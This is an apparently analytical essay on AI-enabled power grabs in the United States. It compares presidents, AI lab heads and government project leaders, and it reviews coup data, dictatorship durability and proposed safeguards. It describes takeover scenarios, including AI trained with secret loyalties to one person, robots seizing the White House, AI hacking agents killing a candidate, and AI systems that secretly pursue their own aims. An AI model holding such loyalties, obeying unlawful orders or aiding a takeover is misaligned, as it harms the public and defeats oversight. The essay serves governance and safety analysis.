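Until a lab has armed force, the government can stop it with ordinary police work. Agents can search its offices and arrest its leaders, and officials can cut the electricity to its data centres, which are too large to hide. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when armed agents arrested him on his plane in 2003. He spent ten years in prison, and the state took most of his oil company.

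Many of the preparations would also be obvious crimes. Breaking into military computers is a federal offence, and a conspiracy to overthrow the US government by force carries up to 20 years in prison. All fifty states ban private military units that act without government authority. An employee who saw the head of a lab stockpiling armed drones would know that something was wrong, whereas the same drones in an Army warehouse would look normal.

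This is a strong argument against a private army but a weaker one against secret loyalties, which nobody can see. Forethought points out that inserting a secret loyalty may not be illegal in itself, although selling such a model to the government under false pretences would probably be fraud. Robot factories are legal too. A raid works only if the government finds out in time and still controls its own systems. If the police and the army depended on the lab's software, shutting down the lab could disable them as well.

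### A company that did get an army

The English East India Company governed more people than most states of its time. Its powers began in 1600 with a royal charter from Elizabeth I, which gave it a monopoly on English trade with the East. In 1661 Charles II allowed it to send warships and to make war and peace with non-Christian rulers. Its forts and soldiers were therefore legal under English law from the start, and the Crown saw them as a cheap way to defend English trade.

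The company became a territorial power in Bengal. In 1757 Robert Clive won the Battle of Plassey with about 3,000 soldiers against an army of perhaps 50,000. He had secretly promised the throne to one of the enemy's commanders, Mir Jafar, who held back his troops. In 1765 the defeated Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The company used this revenue to hire more soldiers and conquer more land to tax. By 1803 it had about 200,000 troops, roughly twice as many as the British Army.

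The East India Company is the best historical evidence that a company can acquire a state's powers. But it conquered territory in India, where the Mughal Empire was breaking up, and it never came close to taking over Britain. When it nearly went bankrupt in 1772, Parliament lent it money and began to regulate it. A government board took charge of its political decisions in 1784, and the Crown took over its territory and army in 1858, after a large part of that army rebelled.

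Companies have also helped to install friendly rulers in weak states. In 1911 Samuel Zemurray, an American banana importer, paid for ships and mercenaries to help a former president of Honduras return to power. The new government rewarded Zemurray with land and tax breaks. Russia's Wagner Group, a private army, turned on a strong state. It had grown to tens of thousands of fighters with money and weapons from the Russian government. In June 2023 its owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, sent a column towards Moscow, but called off the advance within a day and died in a plane crash two months later.

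The East India Company and Wagner were private organizations that states permitted to use force. Likewise, a lab would find it easier to get an army through state contracts to design or run military systems than to build one in secret. Government decisions therefore matter to a power grab by a lab as well as one by the president.

### How often coups and self-coups succeed

According to *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, a later version of Powell and Thyne's dataset lists 491 coup attempts since 1950, and the success rate is still about half. Chin, Carter and Wright's Colpus dataset (2021), which starts in 1946, gives a similar rate. Self-coups appear to succeed much more often. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* cites a dataset by Zhu (2024) of 106 self-coup attempts between 1945 and 2020, of which 86 (81%) succeeded.

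These figures seem to support the stacking argument, but they can't show that a randomly chosen president would have an 81% chance of success, because leaders usually try when they expect to win. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* uses a statistical model designed for this selection problem and finds that the expected chance of success strongly affects whether plotters attempt a coup.

Suppose one president in ten is in a strong position, with an 80% chance of succeeding at a self-coup, and the other nine each have a 20% chance. If only the strong ones try, 80% of recorded self-coups will succeed, even though the average president's chance is 26%. AI could put more presidents in a strong position, which would increase the danger by leading to more attempts but leave the recorded success rate at 80%.

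Many cases also come from countries where the leader had few checks to overcome. About three-quarters of ordinary coup attempts since 1946 took place in dictatorships. In one count of self-coup attempts up to early 2021, a similar share (110 of 148) took place in autocracies. Zhu's data includes leaders who stayed in office by getting around limits on re-election, which is usually easier than closing a parliament.

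Self-coups in democracies have had mixed results. Fujimori succeeded, as did Kais Saied, who suspended Tunisia's parliament in 2021. Castillo and Yoon failed within hours. Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze argue that the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 was a failed self-coup by President Trump.

This evidence doesn't give a success rate for labs. Powell and Thyne define a coup as an attempt by the "military or other elites within the state apparatus", so their dataset excludes a company that acts alone. It is fair to conclude that leaders already in office have often succeeded in power grabs, but that nobody has tried to take over a rich democracy from inside a technology company.

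### An official who turns on the government

Government control would also give one person many of the advantages of both a president and a lab. In another of Forethought's scenarios, the United States puts all frontier AI development into one project in 2030 and appoints Dr. Nathan Reeves to run it. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse superintelligence, so he has these AI systems make all future ones secretly loyal to him. The army's testers find nothing, because the project is far ahead of everyone who could check its work. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

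Like the head of a lab, Reeves controls training, but he doesn't have to win a contract or hide a weapons programme. Designing military AI is his job, and secrecy rules keep outsiders away. His position is weaker than a president's in that the president can dismiss him and soldiers have no duty to obey him.

A president who nationalizes AGI to protect the state from lab executives could give the official appointed to run it a better opportunity to seize power than any executive had. Presidents have misjudged their appointees before. Allende made Pinochet head of the Chilean army less than three weeks before Pinochet overthrew him.

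### The routes compared step by step

The table compares a president, the head of a lab and the head of a government project in an imagined United States a few years after AGI arrives. Several labs compete, and the armed forces have automated some of their work. The percentages are illustrative guesses. Each one assumes that the person has decided to attempt a power grab and that the earlier steps have worked.

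| Step | President | Head of a lab | Head of a government project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls the best AI without effective supervision | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Gets enough armed force that will obey him | 40% | 15% | 35% |
| Avoids exposure, arrest or removal until he acts | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| Wins once he acts openly | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Succeeds at all four | 6% | 1.2% | 3.9% |

The president is five times as likely to succeed as the head of the lab. The lab has the advantage in the first step but loses it in the second, because the president already has lawful command of an army. He can also prepare in the open, and many soldiers and officials will assume that his orders are legal. The same assumption favours him in the last step, since a company that declares itself the government would not benefit from it.

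The ranking depends on a few of these guesses. The next table changes them one at a time.

| Change | President | Head of a lab |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6% | 1.2% |
| One lab supplies most military AI and nobody can detect its loyalties, so its chances rise to 50% in the second step and 60% in the third | 6% | 9.6% |
| Military AI reliably refuses unlawful orders, so the president's chance in the second step falls to 5% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
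| Congress and the labs keep the best AI out of the president's personal control, so his chance in the first step falls to 10% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

A single dominant lab therefore reverses the result. AI that obeys the law also reverses it, because such AI stops a president who openly gives illegal orders but may not stop someone who secretly trained it to make an exception for him. The head of the lab would also be weakened if the AI that does his research refused to insert secret loyalties, as Forethought recommends.

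Moving AGI into a government project would instead raise the chances of a power grab. If it raised the president's chance of succeeding at the first step from 50% to 90%, his overall chance would rise from 6% to nearly 11%. The head of the project, with a 3.9% chance, would also replace the head of the lab, who has a 1.2% chance. The stacking argument is strongest in this comparison, because nationalization would help both the president and the official most likely to betray him.

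### Who would try

A president might be more likely than a lab head to succeed at a power grab and still be less of a danger, if he were much less likely to try. Suppose that over ten years there is a 5% chance that a president attempts a power grab, and the same chance for the head of each of five labs. With the chances of success in the first table, the expected number of successful power grabs is 0.003 from the presidency and 0.003 from all the labs together. The totals are equal because each lab head's attempt is a fifth as likely to succeed as a president's, but there are five lab heads.

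The assumption that attempts are equally likely is hard to defend, though. If people try when they expect to win, the heads of labs should try less often, because they are less likely to succeed. If each has a 1% chance of trying, the labs' total falls to 0.0006. A president who expects to be prosecuted after leaving office also has a motive that a rich executive usually lacks. An executive might instead fear that the government is about to take his company, or that a rival will soon overtake it and he has to act before then.

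In the AXRP interview, Davidson put the chance that someone attempts an AI-enabled coup in the United States and succeeds at about 10%, a number he called "very made up". He reached it partly by imagining two uncertain steps with a 40% chance each, which multiply to 16%. He wondered whether the estimate should be higher because there is more than one route to a coup. He did not say how much of the 10% came from presidents and how much from labs.

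## Whether a state-based takeover would last longer

The fifth premise of the stacking argument claims that a president is more likely than the head of a lab to seize power and that he would keep it for longer. The first claim may be true, but the second doesn't follow from it. The evidence on how long rulers keep power comes mostly from past dictatorships, whose rulers all depended on other people.

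Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, distinguish how long a ruler stays in office, how long his regime lasts, and how long his country goes without democracy. By a regime they mean the rules, often unwritten, about which group leaders come from and who can influence them. In Iran in 1979, for example, clerics replaced the Shah's regime with another autocracy. Across 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. A country could therefore remove a ruler who had seized power with AGI and remain an autocracy.

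### How dictators lose power

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik studies dictators who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, which excludes natural deaths, elections and orderly successions. Of the 303 whose fall he could explain, more than two-thirds lost power to insiders such as generals, ministers and party colleagues. The last column gives our view of what AGI would have to do to prevent each ending.

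| What removed the dictator | Number | Share | What AGI would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 205 | 68% | Replace the generals and officials he depends on |
| A popular uprising | 32 | 11% | Find the organizers early and replace soldiers who might not shoot |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% | Keep the country running without the protesters' work |
| Assassins | 20 | 7% | Detect plots and guard him |
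| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% | Keep up with other countries' weapons |

Svolik explains that a dictator's allies can restrain him only by threatening to overthrow him. Because a rebellion might fail, they may let him gradually take more power until they are too weak to stop him. Svolik calls such rulers established autocrats, and their inner circles rarely overthrow them. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign invasion removed Saddam Hussein, and an uprising overthrew Muammar Gaddafi.

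Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) find in *After Putin* the same pattern among personalist leaders, who hold power themselves instead of sharing it with a party or a junta. Of those who had ruled for at least 20 years and were in power after the Cold War, 40% died in office, 20% fell to protests and 13% to civil war. Coups were rare, but these leaders had already survived the years when coups are most likely, so their record is weak evidence about a ruler who has just taken over.

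Personal rule has usually been less durable than party rule. Among authoritarian regimes since 1946 that had ended by 1998, military regimes lasted about 9 years on average, personalist ones 15 and single-party ones 23. A party can change its leader without losing power, and it gives ambitious members a reason to wait their turn. An AGI workforce that obeyed one person would create an extreme form of personal rule, so the averages alone suggest it would be fairly short-lived. It might last longer if AGI removed the usual causes of collapse.

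### Generals, protesters and strikers

Insiders are dangerous to a dictator because other people follow them. If the troops are robots that obey only the dictator, a general has nobody to lead against him. A dictator with such an army could become an established autocrat soon after taking power, without first spending years winning small contests with his allies.

But he couldn't replace his allies immediately, and they would expect to be replaced. A general who expects to lose his command to a machine has a good reason to stage a coup before it happens. The ruler could promise his allies a rich retirement, but they would have to trust him to keep paying people he no longer needed. The period between a takeover and full automation could therefore be more dangerous for him than the years after a takeover were for past dictators.

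Uprisings also tend to succeed when soldiers stop obeying. In December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's dictator, ordered his security forces to disperse a hostile crowd in Bucharest. The protests spread and the army refused to keep using force. Soldiers soon arrested him and, after a brief trial, executed him. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that elites generally agreed on using repression under long-serving leaders who died in office, while senior figures had often defected from the leaders who were forced out. Robots built to obey would not defect, so protesters would have to defeat them or make using them too damaging for the ruler.

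Workers can bring down a ruler by going on strike. In late 1978 striking Iranian oil workers cut off most of the Shah's export income, and he left the country in January 1979. AI could make such a strike harmless to a ruler only if it could run both the oil fields and the company's offices. It could find the organizers well before it could do all that work, and the study of facial recognition in China suggests that even limited AI surveillance reduces unrest.

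Geddes and colleagues report that dictators are ousted after about seven years on average, or about a 14% chance each year. The next table uses Svolik's shares to estimate roughly how far that chance could fall as the causes of ousters are removed a few at a time.

| Causes that AGI removes | Yearly chance of losing power | Average time until ouster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 7 years |
| Insiders | 4.6% | 22 years |
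| Insiders, uprisings and pressure to democratize | 1.7% | 59 years |
| Everything except foreign intervention | 0.8% | About 130 years |

A man who seized power at 55 and faced no threat from insiders could expect to rule until he was 77. This calculation assumes that removing the threat from insiders wouldn't change the other risks of losing power, which is doubtful because some of the dictators who fell to coups might otherwise have faced an uprising.

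Only the top row describes rulers who have existed. The other rows are extrapolations to AI and robots that could replace generals, soldiers and oil workers, and nobody has built these. The history of dictators is good evidence about which dependencies cause rulers to lose power, but not about whether a ruler could do without them.

### Money that doesn't come from taxpayers

A government that depends on taxes needs its people to work. In the United States, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue. Some oil-rich governments need their citizens' money much less, and political scientists who study this "resource curse" have asked whether it makes those governments more authoritarian.

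In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that oil-rich countries tend to be less democratic. He suggested that their governments can tax people lightly, so people demand less say in how they are governed. These governments can also buy support and pay for strong security forces. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits, and protests there stayed small.

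Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argued in 2025 that AGI could create an "intelligence curse" of the same kind. If AI did most of the work, a ruler could live on the output of data centres and automated factories. He would depend on people even less than a king with oil, who still needs them to serve as soldiers and run his ministries.

The evidence on oil is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over more than a century and found that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies. If they are right, it matters a great deal who owns the source of the money. A president who owned the AGI would be like a king with a national oil company, but if several private labs owned it, he would still have to tax them.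 The head of a lab who seized power would control the income from AGI from the start, an advantage missing from the stacking argument.

### Could AI preserve a regime's goals?

Human institutions change because the people in them die and their successors want different things. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could make it possible to preserve an institution's goals for millions of years or more. They call a long-run outcome locked in when it was seriously uncertain before some event and is much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in society could still change a great deal, as long as it stayed within a narrow range of possibilities.

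In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill summarizes how AGI could make such a regime last. In his scenario, one country, company or alliance dominates the world, writes a constitution, and trains an AGI to understand and enforce it. It puts the AGI in charge of the police and army, or builds every armed robot to obey the constitution and ask the AGI when the meaning is unclear. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack can destroy them all. Newer systems may change as they learn, so it reloads the original from time to time to check whether they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant.

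Storing the original is the easy part. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of a file, and each digit in each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corruption before the next check. If the computer restores each digit by majority vote, it gets a digit wrong only when at least two copies of that digit are corrupted, which has a chance of about three in a trillion. More copies would reduce that chance further.

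Engineers have used this kind of error correction for decades. But nobody has shown that an AGI would faithfully apply a constitution to situations its drafters never imagined, or that the AGI's makers could give it exactly the goals they wanted. An exact copy of a badly trained system would preserve its faults. MacAskill says events like these are likely enough to matter, though he is not confident they will happen.

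The argument also depends on the regime having some protection from outsiders. MacAskill suggests this could happen if one power dominated the world, or if weapons favoured defence so strongly that each country could keep its own system indefinitely. Neither condition requires the ruler to have started out in government.

### What a government already has

A president who cancels an election still has a working state. Judges hear cases, tax offices have records of who owes what, and border guards decide who may leave. Banks accept the treasury's payments, other countries deal with his ambassadors, and most people keep obeying the law out of habit. If the leaders of an AI lab took power, they would still have to secure all of this or build replacements.

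In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, chancellor of Germany. Senior civil servants refused to carry out his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and workers joined a general strike. He gave up after four days. A lab leader who seized power could use AGI to do the civil servants' work, but it would still need access to government records, and banks would still have to accept its payments.

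Recognition by other countries seems to matter less than control at home. After the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion of Afghanistan's reserves. No country formally recognized the new government for almost four years, yet it stayed in power. Starting in 2019, more than 50 countries recognized Venezuela's opposition leader, Juan Guaidó, as president. He never controlled the army or the ministries, and the opposition ended his interim government after four years.

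Recognition by foreign governments could matter more to a ruler who depends on AI, because they could stop him from replacing his hardware. The most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan and are made with machines from the Netherlands. Foreign governments might be more willing to cut off a lab executive who had overthrown a government than a president who claimed to be acting under an emergency law.

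### The lab leader would then hold the state too

All these advantages belong to whoever controls the state. If the head of a lab took over the United States, he would acquire its courts, tax records and borders, and officials would have to decide whether to work for him. This is the convergence objection to the fifth premise. On this view, a president has a better chance than a lab head of seizing power, but the two kinds of rule would become much the same after the first months.

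Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a company is less likely than a government project to dominate the world, because the company's government starts with far more force, can watch the company and can take it over. But it warns that a chief executive whose company built AGI could outwit or ignore his board and become a dictator in practice. The company's disadvantages apply before it takes power, so the note gives no reason to expect its rule to be shorter than a government project's.

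Outsiders have overcome resistance from within the state before. When the Bolsheviks seized power in Russia in November 1917, the State Bank refused to give them money and many civil servants went on strike. The Bolsheviks took the money by force, broke the strike within months, and won a civil war, and their party ruled until 1991. In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue that regimes born in violent revolution tend to be unusually durable, partly because the new rulers destroy the old army and build a loyal one. A lab leader who took power with his own automated army would also have a loyal force, but not the large, committed party that helped the Bolsheviks.

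Suppose a president who seizes power has a 20% chance of losing it in the first year, and a lab leader has a 50% chance because he also has to win over banks, officials and foreign governments. After that, each has a 2% chance of losing power each year. Twenty years after the takeover, there is a 54% chance that the president has kept power and a 34% chance that the lab leader has. The president's rule lasts longer on average, but only because he is more likely to survive the first year.

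The first years seem to be the most dangerous for a ruler. A researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) says that personalist rulers are sometimes overthrown early because they haven't yet purged their rivals. This gives a president a real but temporary advantage.

A lab leader's takeover could even last longer, because a leader who had secretly made the army's AI loyal to him would control it from the beginning, while a president might still depend on the lab's engineers. The convergence objection therefore seems to us strong enough to defeat the general claim that a state-based takeover would last longer. The claim is more convincing for the first months, when the ruler still needs people to accept his authority.

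### Rivals, copies and faults

A ruler who had replaced everyone at home would still face other countries. Forethought's note on world government suggests that those countries could threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, until the leading country shared its AI. They might also steal the model or attack before that country got too far ahead. But Forethought's coup report warns that a very large technical lead could let the leaders of a coup extend their control over the rest of the world.

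A regime can survive even when its rivals are stronger. South Korea and the United States are far richer than North Korea, but the Kim family has ruled it since 1948. Rivals with comparable AI could stop a ruler from conquering other countries but still be unable to remove him from power in his own.

A model can also leak. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted it online. An exiled opposition with a stolen copy of the ruler's AI would still lack his chips and weapons, but it could search the copy for flaws to exploit in the original. The lock-in plan adds to this risk because it protects the AGI from destruction by keeping extra copies, and someone could steal any of them.

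A fault in one system could disable the whole state. In July 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to restart many of them by hand. A ruler who had got rid of his human staff might have nobody to do this. If he kept enough people to recover from a failure, some of them could refuse to help.

The AI might also have goals of its own. Forethought's coup report says that a coup using systems that secretly pursued other aims might succeed for a while, until those systems took power themselves. The ruler would then lose power without the public regaining it.

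Honest advice from AI could help a ruler stay in power longer. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz describe how long-serving personalist leaders surround themselves with "yes men", lose touch with the public and make mistakes. AI could tell such a ruler what people really think, but if he trained it to be loyal above all else, it might learn to flatter him as the yes men do.

### When the ruler dies

Dictatorships often survive the dictator's death. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) describes a study of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases, the regime remained intact through the following year. According to Good Authority, these rulers had been in power for 16 years on average, compared with seven for those who left office in other ways. They had had more time to build a regime that others wanted to keep.

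Personalist regimes do somewhat worse. The researcher in Meduza's interview says about 80% survive for a year after the leader's death, but that is not a demanding test. An older count of 51 personalist regimes found that only four lasted more than a short time after the dictator's death or removal. Even when such a regime ends, democracy may not follow. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that democracy emerged after only 20% of departures by personalist leaders who had ruled for at least 20 years.

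If a ruler's machines obeyed only him, they would have nobody to obey after his death unless he had named an heir. Dictators usually avoid naming one because an heir can gather supporters and push them out early. They have good reason to fear losing office. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of personalist dictators faced exile, prison or death after their removal, compared with 37% of leaders in dominant-party regimes.

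AI might solve this problem by keeping the heir's name secret and obeying the heir only after the ruler dies. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill also considers whether a ruler might live much longer through medical advances, or train an AGI to imitate him closely and continue his rule. These ideas are much more speculative than a secret choice of heir. If either became possible, it would help a former lab executive as much as a former president.

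## Keeping AGI and coercive powers in separate hands

Several safeguards would keep AGI out of a president's personal control, or require him to get someone else's agreement before using it for arrests, surveillance or armed force. The hard part is making them work against a president who already commands the agencies that enforce them.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

The third premise of the stacking argument is that AGI need not refuse a leader's orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should require AI agents in sensitive government jobs to refuse illegal orders, and to refuse to use illegal means to carry out legal ones. The paper calls an agent that is loyal to its boss without these limits an "AI henchman".

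In one example, set in 2032, a president who is losing her re-election campaign has an AI adviser that can pass her orders straight to military systems. She secretly tells a team of AI hacking agents to kill her opponent. They take over his self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge and imitate the coding style of foreign hackers. A human team might have refused the order or told someone about it.

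Suing the government after an abuse is a poor substitute for a refusal to commit it. If a prison warden secretly stops a prisoner's medicine as a punishment and this permanently damages his eyesight, the prisoner can sue the warden personally under US law. If an AI running the prison did the same, he could not sue the software, because it isn't a legal person, and the state might be immune. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that more than forty scholars who met in Cambridge disagreed about whether lawsuits would keep companies' AI within the law, but few disputed that liability would deter government AI less than it deters human officials.

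*Law-Following AI* recommends that agencies test AI agents before deploying them in sensitive jobs, and deploy only those that reach a minimum score for obeying the law. Courts could cancel official orders that came from AI henchmen, and Congress could require government AI agents to run on chips that reject uncertified systems.

This separation would work best against plainly illegal orders, such as an order to assassinate someone. But many steps in a power grab look lawful. A request to check one senator's mortgage looks like an ordinary fraud inquiry, and the agent that receives it may have no way of knowing that officials chose the senator for her politics.

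For orders whose legality is disputed, O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the AI predict how a court would rule, without counting on bribing the judge, hiding evidence or getting a pardon. But many of the rules that bind a president never come before a court. When they do, judges can disagree, as they did over the troops in Washington.

Presidents can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the whole executive branch, usually through Justice Department lawyers. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could make AI disregard these interpretations. If Congress couldn't, a president could get around an AI's refusal by having his lawyers write a memo. Giving judges the last word is also risky, because one district judge could change how every government AI behaves. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the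 country.

The forecasting scenario *AI 2027* suggests that military AI could stay out of a constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. That would help only if all the machines stayed out, since a small share loyal to the plotters could be enough for a coup.

A president who already commands the state could replace a model that refuses his orders with one that doesn't, and his own appointees would probably test the replacement. Congress could assign the testing to a body that reports to it instead. The president might ignore the results, but he would have to replace software across many agencies and regiments, which would be hard to hide.

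### Who can switch the army off

Proposals to split command of military AI among many junior officers, or to require several people to approve large operations, target the fourth premise, that a government already has the force it needs. Forethought's coup report also proposes an off-switch that people can operate remotely, which should be hard-coded so that the AI controlling the weapon cannot override it.

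Amodei would give a court or a legal review panel control of the switch, for the weapons and for the systems that coordinate them. He also suggests training both to seek out and respond to legitimate oversight.

The judges' off switch works only if its signal reaches the robotic weapons, and the president's officers may run the network that carries it. It would be safer if the weapons shut down automatically unless they regularly received a new code from the judges. A president who cut the judges off would then disable his own weapons. In a war, however, an enemy could disable them by jamming the signal, so a country might require the codes only on its own territory.

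A simpler rule would ban the use of autonomous weapons at home. Amodei sees no justification for using them against Americans and would extend the ban to the police. Forethought's coup report more tentatively suggests a similar rule, under which fully autonomous weapons could fight abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI, but human soldiers would have to deal with any human rebellion. The ban would preserve the check described in the second premise, because a president who wanted to close Congress would still need willing soldiers.

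The exception for invaders is a weak point, because a president could claim that protesters work for a foreign power. General-purpose robots are another, since a robot that carries boxes today could carry a rifle after a software update. The coup report therefore argues that the rules should cover any use a machine could quickly be adapted for, regardless of what its makers intended.

A president whose engineers were willing to remove the software locks could still break the ban, but soldiers and the public could easily tell that he had. For example, they would not need a legal opinion to see that an armed robot outside the legislature violated it. The troops in Los Angeles, by contrast, had to work out which kinds of crowd control were legal.

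### Personal data and equal AI

AI can multiply a government's surveillance powers only as far as it has data to read, so Amodei's proposal to stop agencies from buying people's data in bulk also counters the fourth premise. Agencies would still have tax returns and police files, and they would keep the data they had already bought unless the law also made them delete it. An agency might also keep buying data in secret. The law would be harder to evade if it punished data brokers too, because a later government could prosecute the brokers, and state officials could sue them in the meantime.

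His other proposal is that anyone facing government action should have a right to AI as capable as the government's. He suggests basing this right on the Administrative Procedure Act, the constitutional guarantee of due process, or the Sixth Amendment, which gives defendants a right to a lawyer. The Sixth Amendment covers only criminal prosecutions, so a right based on it would not cover deportation.

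Even if citizens had the same AI models as the government, the government could run them more. If prosecutors run 100 copies of a model for a week and the defendant can afford one copy for a day, the government gets 700 times as much work from it. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, proposes giving every citizen a personal allowance of computing power that they can't sell or give away. That would narrow the gap, though a government could still concentrate its resources on a few opponents.

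A defendant also needs to know which model the government used, and a president with a secret model could deny using it. Even if the defendant found out, a judge would have to be willing to enforce this right. The right would not help someone whom officers detained and never brought to court.

### Several suppliers and limits in the contract

The fourth premise is that a government can get AGI simply by buying it. Suppliers could make that harder by writing limits into their contracts, and Forethought's coup report recommends contracts that let either side veto especially dangerous uses. Anthropic set two contractual limits on the Pentagon, but they existed only in writing, and the government could turn to other labs.

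The report rates limits enforced by the technology as more reliable, and counts them among the safeguards that a leader can't remove alone. For example, a supplier could run the model on its own servers and block forbidden requests. But an army will want to do secret work on its own computers, where the supplier can't see what the model is doing.

Buying weapons from several manufacturers doesn't protect against a secret loyalty if they all build on the same lab's model, so the report recommends using different AI projects as well as different manufacturers. This does little to restrain a president, and even helps him replace a supplier that refuses to cooperate.

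A law that put the same limits in every contract would remove that advantage. The president would then have to persuade Congress to change the law or find a company willing to break it. The company's executives could go to prison, though he could pardon them for federal crimes.

### Making a central project safer

If a country does put AGI development into a single national project, Forethought's coup report recommends partnering with companies rather than fully nationalizing development, and letting several organizations sell access to the project's models. Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries would oversee the project. Members of all major parties would learn what the AI can do, who is using it and how much computing power they are using.

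This attacks exclusive access. But some capabilities are too dangerous to share with everyone, so the report treats them differently.

| Capability | Who should have access or oversight |
|---|---|
| Designing weapons | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing the work |
| Hacking | People who protect critical systems first, then others, with several parties monitoring how they use it |
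| AI research | The project's employees and auditors, so that nobody can build a secret loyalty the others can't detect |
| Strategy | The public where possible, and otherwise at least auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how such a project could run from day to day, without taking a position on whether it should exist. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority. Before the project trained a model, used it internally or gave it wider access, its engineers would have to convince a supermajority of the board that the step was safe. Any worried employee could halt a training run at once, but a longer halt would need approval from more senior people.

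Employees could also object through a formal channel modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews technical disputes. Someone else could present the complaint to keep the employee anonymous. Hastings-Woodhouse wants stronger legal protection for whistleblowers, because existing law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove before any harm has happened.

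Most of this design deals with AI escaping human control, and a power grab from inside the project is only one of several crises the project should plan for. The board could slow down an ambitious project head, but it would do less against a president who dismissed its members. In 2025 Trump dismissed members of several boards whose independence Congress had written into law.

Foreign governments could check a president's control of AGI, because a president can't dismiss them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sketches a project with nine founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Germany. The leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches for its data centres. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the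 founding members. Those decisions would include setting the rules about whom the AI obeys, which should prohibit loyalty to any one country or person.

The project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founding members, for example by secret sharing. Suppose the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each country gets a different point on the line. No country can work out the key from its own point, because lines through that point can cross the axis at any height. Any two countries can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key. More complicated curves can raise the number of countries that must cooperate to three or more.

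Under an international project, a president who tried to run a new copy of the model would need help from abroad. Of the arrangements discussed here, only this one puts some of the people who could refuse him outside his power. But half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, and a computer has to decrypt a model to run it, so soldiers who seized a working data centre might get the model before anyone could shut the centre down. Forethought also suspects that the United States would reject foreign kill switches. It favours an international project only tentatively, partly because well-regulated private development might concentrate power less.

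### AI for courts and legislatures

Fisher argues that laws alone can't control an executive with superintelligence, because Congress would be too slow to see what the executive was doing. He wants Congress to have AI as strong as the president's and as much total computing power. Automated inspectors working for Congress would read every input and output of the executive's AI agents, along with the agents' recorded reasoning. If the inspectors found illegal conduct, Congress could quickly stop paying for the computing power those agents run on.

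Human inspectors already do some of this work. The Inspector General Act of 1978 placed independent inspectors general inside federal agencies, but the president can remove them. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, and a judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. A president could not dismiss software that Congress runs, but he could order agencies to cut off its access to their records, and Congress would then have to go to court.

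Cutting off money is also hard, because Congress would normally have to pass a law to take back money it has already granted, and the president could veto that law. Congress would have more control if it funded the AI one month at a time. The president would then need a majority in both houses every month to keep the AI running, unless the government already owned the computers and he could get electricity for them.

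AI could also help courts keep up. To cut the 120 unlawful orders in the earlier example to 12, courts would have to decide each case in about 18 days instead of six months. AI could do the research and drafting that quickly, but judges would still need time to hear both sides.

These tools reduce the advantage a president gets from working faster than the other branches. But they can't make a legislature controlled by his own party act on what it learns, or make officials obey a court ruling.

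### Laws and bills by late 2026

Most of these safeguards were still proposals in late 2026. Rules for military AI had advanced furthest, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing Pentagon review of autonomous weapons into law, so a defence secretary could no longer abolish it alone. Human operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to record how it chose its targets. The draft would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon and create a register of failures and near misses.

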